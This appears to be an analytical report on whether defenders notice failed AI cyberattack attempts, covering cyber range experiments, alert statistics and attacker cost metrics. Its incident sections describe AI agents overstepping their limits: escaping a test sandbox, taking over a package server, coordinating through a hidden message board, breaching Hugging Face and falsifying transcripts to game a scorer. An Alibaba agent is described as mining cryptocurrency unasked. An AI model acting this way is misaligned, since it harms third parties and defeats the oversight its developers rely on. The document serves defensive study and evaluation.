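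AISI's Ghanem (2025) pointed out in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that hacking puzzles rarely include good defensive monitoring. He said that whether a model can avoid getting caught by that monitoring is "probably the first thing that I want to check" when evaluating these risks. He wanted ranges with realistic defensive tools, so that testers could record whether an agent set them off. He said such ranges are scarce partly because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

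Progress since then has been slow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reported that a later version succeeded six times in ten, says the institute is adding active defences to its tests. Another AISI post, on models whose weights anyone can download, still describes the institute's ranges as lacking defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. Research outside government has the same gap. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to simulate attackers, notes that its agents' logs contain several kinds of action that standard monitoring products look for, but it leaves measuring how many would trigger a high-confidence alert to future work.

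### AI attackers against AI defenders

A few researchers have put an attacker and a defender on the same network. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments on two professional cyber ranges with monitoring software. One range copied a company network of about 20 machines. The other, a military exercise, had about 15 machines belonging to two organisations.

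The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to the Russian, Chinese or North Korean government. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or the much smaller alias2-mini. It started 30 minutes before the attacker to secure the network, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. Each combination of hacking group, range and defender ran once.

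| Range and defender | Attacker noticed | Never noticed | No result | Machines taken over in each experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 8 |
| Company, alias2-mini | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 to 12 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Military, alias2-mini | 1 | 1 | 3 | None in four, 2 in one |

The three experiments without a result include one in which the attacker crashed the range's console and one in which it broke in only after the defender's session had ended. In the other 17, the defenders noticed 13 attackers. Opus 4.6 noticed nine out of ten and alias2-mini four out of seven, but with so few experiments that difference could be due to chance. alias2-mini never noticed one attacker that had made more than 80,000 password guesses.

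Defenders who noticed took between eight minutes and about two hours, with a median of 30 minutes. That is far quicker than the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations of real break-ins, but the defenders in these experiments were watching constantly, and every experiment contained an attack.

Whether the defender noticed the attacker had little to do with who won. Balassone and colleagues count all ten company experiments as wins for the attacker, including the seven in which the defender noticed it. The fastest detection, at eight minutes, came in the experiment where the attacker went on to take over 12 machines, the most in any of the ten. On the military range, the attackers made no progress while the defender was active, whether or not it had noticed them.

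Balassone and colleagues attribute the military result to how the network was divided into closed-off sections. On the company range, the most useful thing a defender did was change the security tools' default passwords before the attack reached them. Both measures lower s, and neither is a response to a failed attempt, so neither should count towards c.

Only the military experiments ended in failure for the attacker, so only they are relevant to c. Defenders noticed six of the seven attackers with a reported result (86%), but there is little sign that this ended the campaigns. The attackers carried on until they ran out of workable routes and kept repeating the same scans. Using 86% for c anyway, with s = 5%, would put a ceiling of about 6% on the chance of eventual success. Using zero, the value implied by AISI's basic alerting product, would give no ceiling. The published evidence rules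 out few values of c between these two.

The contrast between the two ranges is a little weaker than ten wins against ten defences suggests. One company experiment counted as a win for the attacker, although it took over only two machines and the defender kept it at the edge of the network. The paper defines a compromise as control of the whole domain or at least three machines. In a military experiment, an attacker that also took two machines counted as defeated.

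The defenders may also deserve less credit on the military range than the results suggest. In earlier work on the same two ranges, an unopposed AI attacker needed about four hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the military one. Five and a half hours might therefore have been too short even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers ran out of options well before the end. That is plausible for most of the experiments, but not for the one in which the attacker broke through after the defender had stopped.

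Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the company range with and without Opus 4.6 defending it. With the defender, the attacker progressed about three times more slowly and took over fewer machines. The difference measures the effect of having a defender, but it combines preparation before the attack with the response during it. Separating the two would take a third version of the test, in which the defender secures the network and leaves before the attack.

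A more careful attacker might also be noticed less often. None of the attackers in these tests used the usual methods of concealment, even when imitating groups known for them. Balassone and colleagues plan to test whether instructions that focus on stealth would change this.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Seven of the eleven are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which makes both alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two networks. The paper declares no competing interests. This matters most for its claim that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6. On the company range, the attacker took over an average of 9.8 machines when alias2-mini defended the network and 4.6 when Opus 4.6 did. The smaller model matches the larger one only if losing two machines counts the same as losing twelve.

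### False alarms and returning intruders

Testers and the judges or defenders they employ usually know that an attack is under way. A real security team has to find the attack among the activity of ordinary users, which can lower c sharply even if the monitoring is good.

Suppose a monitoring product flags 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions, and one session in 10,000 is an attack. Every 10,000 sessions will then produce about 100 false alarms and usually one real alert. If the team can check only a fifth of its alerts and can't tell which are more serious, it will investigate 18% of attacks, so c can be no higher than 18%. These figures are invented, but they show how a product can flag most attacks and still leave most attackers free to try again.

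Acting on a false alarm also does harm, because cutting off a machine interrupts the people using it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with human operators on a range that could include simulated users. The humans were the best at avoiding false alerts. The automated defender with the best overall score led the others largely because it disabled fewer machines. A company that can tolerate few interruptions will set its defences to react less readily than a tester would, which will lower its c.

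*BlueSTAR* (2026), the most recent test with live defenders, shows how much can depend on the response. Its defensive system has a simple first tier and, above that, a language model that compares signs of trouble across machines and over time. The researchers tested it on two live ranges against seven attacks modelled on real intrusions. In one attack, where the signs of a break-in were too erratic for a fixed alarm threshold, the full system kept all five of the flags it was protecting, while the first tier alone lost them all. Because the attacks were modelled on real intrusions, the test is better evidence about defenders than about how visible AI agents are.

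In another attack, the intruder kept returning with a stolen login. The first tier noticed the intruder and ended the session every time, but its c was zero because the intruder could always return. The full system went on to block the login.

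## Have failed attempts given warning in real incidents?

Tests have not shown how often defenders notice an AI agent's failures and then stop it, but real incidents show what people did with the warnings they had. The best documented incident is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the previous two months, agents at OpenAI had left many traces of similar behaviour, and staff had noticed some of them.

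A failed attempt is useful as a warning only if the logs record it, someone notices it and understands what it means, and the organisation acts. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives enough dates to check each step.

### Two months of signals

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through the package server, an internal service that supplied agents with software. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. OpenAI later reconstructed the episode but reports no response at the time.

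Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Although the agents should have been working separately, others found such notes and added their own.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and several cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not report how the team interpreted this or whether it told the security staff. Agents kept reaching the internet through the server for nearly six more weeks.

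On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server. They were taking part in ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search across a network for services that respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

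Heavy use by the agents crashed the server late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server at administrator level. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about it or see why communication between agents mattered.

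OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents regained internet access, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Some of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Repairing the server had closed the old routes to the internet, but the model may already have learned to look for new ones.

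The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by staff of METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Traffic peaked on 11 July, when about 60% of it concerned the attack. Nobody at OpenAI intervened. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unidentified AI system had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

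The alert that led to containment came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the alert flagged unusual requests involving the package server's access rights. OpenAI treats these attacks as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

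On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during the investigation, but Hugging Face had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI went on to block ExploitGym, a common-cause shutdown that stopped every agent in the evaluation, whatever it had been doing.

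### Where the response failed

OpenAI's records contained traces of all six episodes in the table, so the table covers only what people did with them.

| Date | Signal | Did anyone notice at the time? | Did they understand it? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent fails to reach the internet and leaves a file behind | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | No | Nothing reported |
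| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and use a message board | Yes, an internal team | Unclear | Nothing reported |
| 27 June | Port sweep inside the research network | Yes, after an alert | In part: they traced it to the evaluation | Let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Outage and takeover of the package server | Yes, after the outage | In part: they saw the takeover but not what the board meant | Rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
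| 8–13 July | Renewed internet access and the attack on Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | No | Nothing until 19 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving access rights | Yes, after an alert | Yes, by the next day | Stopped the evaluation |

Staff noticed four of the six episodes and ended the activity after one. These counts don't estimate how often failures lead to detection or shutdown, because each row combines many attempts, some of which succeeded. An evaluator who counted only alerts would still have overestimated how well OpenAI was protected.

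The decision on 27 June is the most revealing because the responders already knew which evaluation was responsible, that agents were communicating, and that the server gave the agents a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have expected hacking in a hacking test, and so seen a port sweep as a model doing its job slightly outside the intended area. OpenAI says that new kinds of agent behaviour can fall between its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising them can take expertise from several teams.

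The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it addressed only part of OpenAI's problem. Staff treated the takeover as a server flaw and fixed that flaw. The agents were still persistent and still tended to share discoveries. When cyber evaluations restarted, they found a different flaw within about a day.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started later and got out through a flaw nobody had known about. OpenAI claims only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", not that an earlier response would have prevented the breach. To prevent it, OpenAI would probably have had to work out why agents were cheating and change the training or the tests, as well as stop one run.

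The evidence for the signals before July comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July and did not review the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its conduct look good, but the report includes several decisions that reflect badly on the company, and those parts are more credible as a result.

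Logs can also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Those attempts were mainly meant to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to hide from human reviewers. An actor that wanted to stay hidden might leave a much less useful record.

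### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The system found the intruder by connecting several signals rather than from any single alert.

The investigators later recovered a very full record of the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, reconstructs it, and an accompanying replay puts the total at 17,613 actions in four and a half days, between 9 and 13 July.

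Hugging Face had less time than that suggests. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze, says the 3,779 actions on the first day went into escaping from OpenAI's test environment and setting up a way to send commands. The agents spent most of the second day searching quietly. They first extracted confidential settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and took their last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That gave Hugging Face less than two and a half days, although about 12,700 of the actions took place from 11 to 13 July.

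Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack. According to noze, detection came late because the alerts did not get the high priority they deserved and nobody connected them in time. The disclosure says that connecting signals exposed the attack, which is consistent with noze's account if the connection came near the end. The agents also did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend responses had been slower.

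Defenders had some time to respond even after the break-in began. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, eleven and a half hours after the first leak of settings. They gained administrator-level access to internal groups of servers that night, at 22:43 according to noze's summary or around midnight according to OpenAI's report. If Hugging Face had taken five and a half hours to respond to an alert, as OpenAI did on 19 July, an alert at the first leak would have let it cut the agents off before they ran any commands. With an alert at the first command, it would have stopped them about an hour before 22:43, but after they had stolen several credentials.

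The records were hard to interpret. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the agents had taken, and investigators had to decode the rest. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and within hours finished an analysis that it says would usually take days. The delay came after detection, but a company deciding whether to shut down a system could face the same problem.

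Hugging Face also had clues to the attacker's identity. The address of OpenAI's package server appeared in its investigation, but its announcement on 16 July said it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over the server in June, but did not connect this with the announcement. The companies made the connection only when they discussed the stolen credentials on 20 July.

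Even the agents' motive was hard to infer from their actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concludes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. A developer is better placed than a victim to interpret a failed attempt, because the victim sees only the model's actions while the developer can usually see its reasoning too, but this helps only if someone reads the reasoning in time.

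### A different misreading at Alibaba

Staff at the Chinese technology company Alibaba made a different mistake when they saw similar signals. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on training an agent called ROME, describes a burst of firewall alerts that showed training servers trying to reach internal network resources and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

The team took the alerts seriously but first treated them as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. The violations then recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic appeared when the agent was using tools and running code. Nobody had asked the agent to explore the network or mine cryptocurrency.

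Alibaba's staff saw at once that the alerts were serious but misjudged their likely source. OpenAI's responders on 27 June identified the source correctly but underestimated the severity. Either error can leave an agent free to try again. A team that suspects an outside intruder may change passwords and tighten the firewall while the agent carries on training, and a team that blames a test may see no reason to act.

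Repeated bursts of traffic helped Alibaba's team find the cause. A single burst would have had several possible explanations, but only one of them explained well why the traffic kept returning when the agent was active. If the agent had quietly succeeded on its first attempt, the team would have had much less to compare.

### Why failures can give warning

An unlikely goal usually takes many attempts. With s = 5%, an actor fails 19 times on average before its first success, if nobody stops it. Defenders can miss nearly all of those failures and still have a good chance of stopping the campaign. In the earlier calculation for c = 5%, each failure had a one-in-twenty chance of ending the campaign, and the actor's chance of eventual success was 51%.

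Failures also tend to be easier to record than successes. An attempt often fails because a control blocked it, and the control can log what it blocks. An actor that gets through by using an unknown flaw may not trigger any rule, since nobody has written one for that flaw.

An agent that keeps failing may also start to behave more strangely. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Each of them was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the board. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so the group failed more often than it would have if each agent had worked alone.

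Defenders get fewer warnings as models improve. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − s)/s, which falls from 19 at s = 5% to 2.3 at 30% and 0.7 at 60%. The earlier and later versions of Claude Mythos Preview had success rates of 30% and 60% on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". Defenders who rely on seeing several failed attempts first would have had two or three warnings on average from the earlier version and often none from the later one.

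The OpenAI case supports this argument only in part. Its timeline includes several clear failures: the attempt to get online on 8 May, three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, and another that OpenAI's network controls blocked on 9 July. OpenAI reports no response to any of them. Staff did notice internet access on 26 May, but that attempt had succeeded. The July outage was a side effect of agents using the server too heavily after they had taken it over. Only the port sweep on 27 June resembles a warning from failure, because most services probed in such a sweep do not respond.

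A blocked attempt may be easy to ignore because it looks like evidence that the defence works. On 9 July, the network controls blocked the agent's first attempt, and the agent then found a way around them. Someone who saw only the blocked attempt could reasonably have felt reassured. To treat it as a warning, they would have had to ask why an agent in a closed test was trying to get out and what it would try next.

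### When most alerts are harmless

AI developers face the same false-alarm problem as other security teams, because most of their agents' failures are harmless. An agent may request a blocked web address because it is trying to escape, or because its instructions refer to a file that no longer exists. Both explanations applied on 8 May, because the agent was trying to get around its restrictions so that it could finish a spreadsheet.

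Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents, and one in 1,000 makes a serious attempt to break out. A monitor raises an alert for 80% of the agents that try and 2% of the rest. These figures are invented, though OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations.

| | Agents | Agents that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to break out | 20 | 16 |
| Not trying to break out | 19,980 | 400 |
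| Total | 20,000 | 416 |

Only 16 of the 416 alerts, or about 4%, are real. A responder who dismissed every alert would be right 96% of the time but would miss every breakout the monitor had caught. If most earlier alerts from cyber evaluations had been false alarms, the on-call staff's advice on 27 June may have seemed reasonable. OpenAI has not published the number of earlier alerts.

Now suppose the developer also watches for a second signal, such as a new administrator account. Half of the agents that are really trying to break out produce it, and so does one in 500 of the others. Among the 416 agents that have already raised an alert, eight real cases and about one harmless case will show both signals, so an alert backed by the second signal is real about 91% of the time. Connecting signals, as Hugging Face's system eventually did, makes alerts more reliable. But waiting for the second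 signal misses half of the real cases that the first one caught, and delays the response to the rest.

The improvement also depends on the two signals being independent. If a faulty software tool caused both signals in 10% of the harmless cases, 40 harmless agents would show both along with the eight real ones, and only 17% of the double alerts would be real. Ordinary faults often produce several symptoms, so a developer would have to measure how often harmless runs show both signals before relying on the combination.

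How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on how much harm a missed breakout does compared with a needless pause. In the example, pausing after every alert means 25 needless pauses for each real breakout, which is worthwhile if a missed breakout does more than 25 times as much harm as a needless pause. A breach like the one at Hugging Face probably does. SANS's *SEC536*, a course description from an American security-training organisation, says that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real malicious software.

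OpenAI's new rules move in this direction. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders let a run continue although they had found real misuse of a server. Under the new rules, they would be expected to pause a run even if they were only unsure whether the alert was false.

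The rule will work only if staff can keep up with the alerts. At 30 minutes each, the 416 alerts in the example would take 208 hours. If that work fell within a few days, a small team would have to pause many harmless runs or start approving alerts without a proper check. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds. This would protect against a missed call, but not against a tired responder wrongly dismissing the alert.

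### Signals chosen in hindsight

The table of six signals makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators compiled it after the breach, when they knew which server, evaluation and model to look for. OpenAI examined millions of past runs in this way and says hindsight improved its ability to find the relevant behaviour. On-call staff in June would have had to pick the same events out of all the other network activity.

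On 26 May, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a program there that relayed their web traffic. This happened in an unrelated research project, and OpenAI has found no evidence of a link to the July attack on the same company, though in hindsight it looks like an early stage of that attack. Counting it as a missed warning would mean matching the two events by their target alone. It still warranted investigation, because the agents were using other people's credentials.

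To learn how much warning such signals give, a developer would need to examine all similar alerts, not only those that came before a breach. It could list every such alert over several months and count how many preceded serious harm. Neither OpenAI nor Alibaba has published such a count. The known cases are also limited to incidents serious enough to write about, so they leave out agents that someone stopped early and agents that nobody noticed.

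The same problem affects OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring system, which reads the reasoning and actions of its models. OpenAI says the system would have alerted the security team to the first relevant activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to stop them under the new rules. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident and gives no false-alarm rate. If the system also flags hundreds of harmless runs each week, responders will again have to decide which alerts matter.

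## When does a failed cyberattack cost the attacker only money?

When defenders miss a failed attempt or dismiss it as harmless, the attacker can try again. For some attackers, another attempt costs a few dollars in computing. Others have only one stolen login for one network, and they may have already used it up in the failed attempt.

According to Irregular, a failed cyberattack costs only money when the attacker is trying many targets, but it can also have legal or political consequences when a skilled group is pursuing a single well-defended target.

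### Expected cost per success

For attackers with many targets, Irregular recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, s. Irregular gives two examples from its tests of an unnamed leading model.

| Challenge | s | Average cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
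|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The success rates look low, but many criminals could afford these sums. Irregular therefore argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved.

The $965 may overstate what a real attacker would pay. Irregular chose to let failed attempts run for up to 1,000 steps, while the average successful attempt cost only $7.15. If every success had cost $10 or less, an attacker who stopped each attempt at $10 would have paid at most $240 per success.

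The metric is also useful when a model never solves a challenge. If all n attempts fail, s could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of what the tester spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the tester abandoned after $2. By this rule, a success on the first task probably costs more than $3,300, while the tester can conclude only that a success on the second probably costs more than 67 cents.

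*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) takes the same ratio from a framework by Erol and colleagues and applies it to AI agents that write rules for security software. If a checking program rejects a rule, the agent writes another, and the only loss is the money spent on the rejected rule. A failed attack on someone else's network can lose the attacker much more.

### Adding what a failure uses up

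Irregular's two figures count only the cost of running the model. A failed attempt on a live system can also burn an asset, meaning that the attacker can no longer use it. The asset might be an account, a stolen password, a rented server, or an undisclosed flaw that the software's maker repairs after someone notices the attack. Adding the cost of replacing these assets gives

expected cost per success = (cost per attempt) / s + (1 − s)/s × b × A

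where b is the share of failures that burn an asset, A is the cost of replacing it, and (1 − s)/s is the average number of failures for each success.

With s = 4.16%, the attacker fails about 23 times for each success. Suppose half of those failures lose an asset that costs $500 to replace (both figures are invented). The lost assets add about $5,760, which raises the expected cost per success from $965 for computing alone to about $6,700. Computing is then about a seventh of the total. At that loss rate, lost assets cost this attacker more than computing if each costs more than $84 to replace.

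The same assumptions change which challenge is cheaper. At s = 1.7%, there are about 58 failures per success, so the cost of the encryption challenge rises from $224 to about $14,700, more than twice that of the other challenge. But an attacker might be able to work on an encryption problem privately and burn nothing, so an evaluator would need to estimate b separately for each task.

Better models reduce these losses even if asset prices stay the same. *Irregular's Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on long attack scenarios of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a task with those success rates, average failures per success would fall from 2.7 to 0.7. With the same invented losses, burned assets would cost $174 per success instead of $676.

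### What money can replace

Losing an asset that the attacker can buy again makes each success more expensive but does not limit the number of attempts, as long as the attacker can pay. A criminal with $10,000 could expect about ten successes at $965 each, or one or two at $6,700 each, and more with a larger budget.

An asset that the attacker cannot replace limits the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker has one login for the only network it wants to enter, s is 4.16%, and half of all failures make the login unusable. Its chance of ever succeeding is then 8%, the same as the detection ceiling for c = 50%, because losing the only way in has the same effect as being stopped. With five such logins, used one after another, the chance is 34%, and extra money would not change either figure.

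Whether an asset is replaceable depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who loses a login for one online shop can use a login for another shop, but a spy who loses the only login for a particular ministry may have no other way in. A government cannot buy back its ability to deny an operation after someone exposes it, though Irregular notes that some attackers care little about public accusations.

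AI is making some assets easier to replace. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, labelled GTG-20006, which was among those the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. When security products recognised the operation's malicious software, AI agents rebuilt the software without waiting for a human programmer. Detection used to force such groups to redevelop their software, which was slow and expensive. Anthropic argues that AI now shifts that burden back onto defenders, at least in theory.

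Undisclosed flaws may also be getting easier to replace. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose automated research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. If they were all real, a group working at that rate could replace a flaw every two or three days. But the next flaw might be in a product that the target doesn't use, so a steady supply is more useful to an attacker with many targets than to an attacker with one.

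A flaw can also remain useful to an attacker after developers have fixed it. *Irregular's Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which developers added a fix to a program's public source code 55 minutes before the model started. The model found the fix, identified the flaw it repaired, and broke into the unrepaired version about four hours after starting. The developers released the repaired version four days after adding the fix. An attacker may therefore still have days to use a flaw against other targets after it has been discovered.

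Some attackers do not pay for computing. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to AI models. Each attempt cost this attacker almost no money, but it put the stolen keys at risk.

### GTG-1002

The many-targets model had its first large test in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes it was working for the Chinese state. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work.

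Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four to six, the group got into 13–20% of its targets. Like the skilled groups Irregular has in mind, it worked for a state and attacked valuable targets, but it had a list of organisations and could accept failure at most of them. The number of acceptable substitutes for a target is therefore a better guide to what an attacker loses by failing than the attacker's identity is.

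Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. It does not mention a warning from any target. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its systems for detecting similar misuse.

The group lost its accounts and, at least for a time, the AI system that did most of its work. It may also have lost access to the networks of victims who acted on Anthropic's warnings. Accounts are usually easy to replace, and most of the group's tools were publicly available, so it could keep using them. The group also seems to have passed its access to some networks to other teams, and banning its Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks. Anthropic gives no estimate of what the campaign cost or how long it would take to rebuild.

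The group also had to spend time that Irregular's metric leaves out. People had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed that passwords worked when they did not, or presented public information as an important discovery. In one example, Anthropic estimates that a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that took Claude between one and four hours. With s = 4.16% and ten minutes of checking per attempt, an operator would spend about four hours checking results for each success.

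### Wider campaigns in 2026

The clearest figures on cost come from a campaign against online shops. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, Reuters, October 2026) reports the findings of Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge. From 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100. Fagerland estimated that the computing cost about $5,000, or $50 per success. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (iXBT, a Russian technology site, 2026) adds that NorForge put the average cost of a job at about $5, including jobs that failed or stopped early. The average success rate across the groups NorForge studied was about 10%, which also gives $50 per success.

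About 11 attempts failed for each site the hacker broke into. These failures do not seem to have hurt the hacker much. Fagerland found the campaign because the hacker had left the control panel of Cairn, the software that coordinated the agents, open to the internet. If each failure had carried a 1% risk of ending the campaign, the campaign would have had about a one in 60,000 chance of surviving 1,100 failures. The true risk was probably far below 1%, although this hacker was the most prolific Fagerland found, and campaigns that ended early would have been harder to find.

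A $50 success may also be worth very little. SharkNinja, an appliance company, said the hacked site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive data. The expected cost per success covers only what an attacker pays to get in, so an evaluator would still have to estimate what the access is worth.

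*AWS's AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against harder targets. The attacker usually moved on to an easier one, which loses little when another target is always available.

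*Cybernews' Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes a campaign called BOSSAI, which the security company Acronis reported in November 2026. Its operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. In Thailand, the agents identified 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of the universities.

| Campaign | Targets | Breached | How investigators found it |
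|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | Anthropic detected sustained activity |
| Firewalls, early 2026 | Not reported | Over 600 devices | AWS found the attacker's files on a public server |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | 42 organisations | At least 14 | Not reported |
| Online shops, autumn 2026 | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 | NorForge found an open control panel |
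| BOSSAI, reported November 2026 | Hundreds of organisations | Several | Acronis found a misconfigured server |

In three of these campaigns, investigators found the attackers because they had been careless with their own servers. The published accounts include no case where an alert from a failed attempt at a target exposed the attackers. This supports the idea that failure in a wide campaign usually costs only money, but the evidence is skewed because companies that block an attack rarely publish the details.

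The same bias makes reported incidents a poor source for s. *The Hacker News' Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that of the first five attacks with AI agents that Switzerland confirmed, four (80%) had succeeded, compared with about 8% for the online shops. Authorities are probably more likely to learn of successful attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of 289 reported attacks, similarly warns that it includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

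Anthropic's 2026 report describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor that was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using much the same method each time. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed. It could use one company instead of another as a way in, but no other company's data could replace the model.

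### When separate targets share what they see

When an attacker has many targets, a failed attempt on one costs more than money if it makes the others harder to attack. This may happen if the targets share information about attacks, or if one AI provider can see all the attempts.

Suppose each failure has a chance c of ending the whole campaign. The attacker will then have, on average, this many successes before someone stops it:

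s / ((1 − s) × c)

For an attacker that succeeds at one target in 12, this gives about 91 successes if c = 0.1% and nine if c = 1%. Spending more money would not raise either number. But even at c = 1%, the attacker has a 90% chance of at least one success. Sharing information can therefore prevent most of the damage from a wide campaign while barely changing the chance of at least one success, which is what pass@k is meant to measure.

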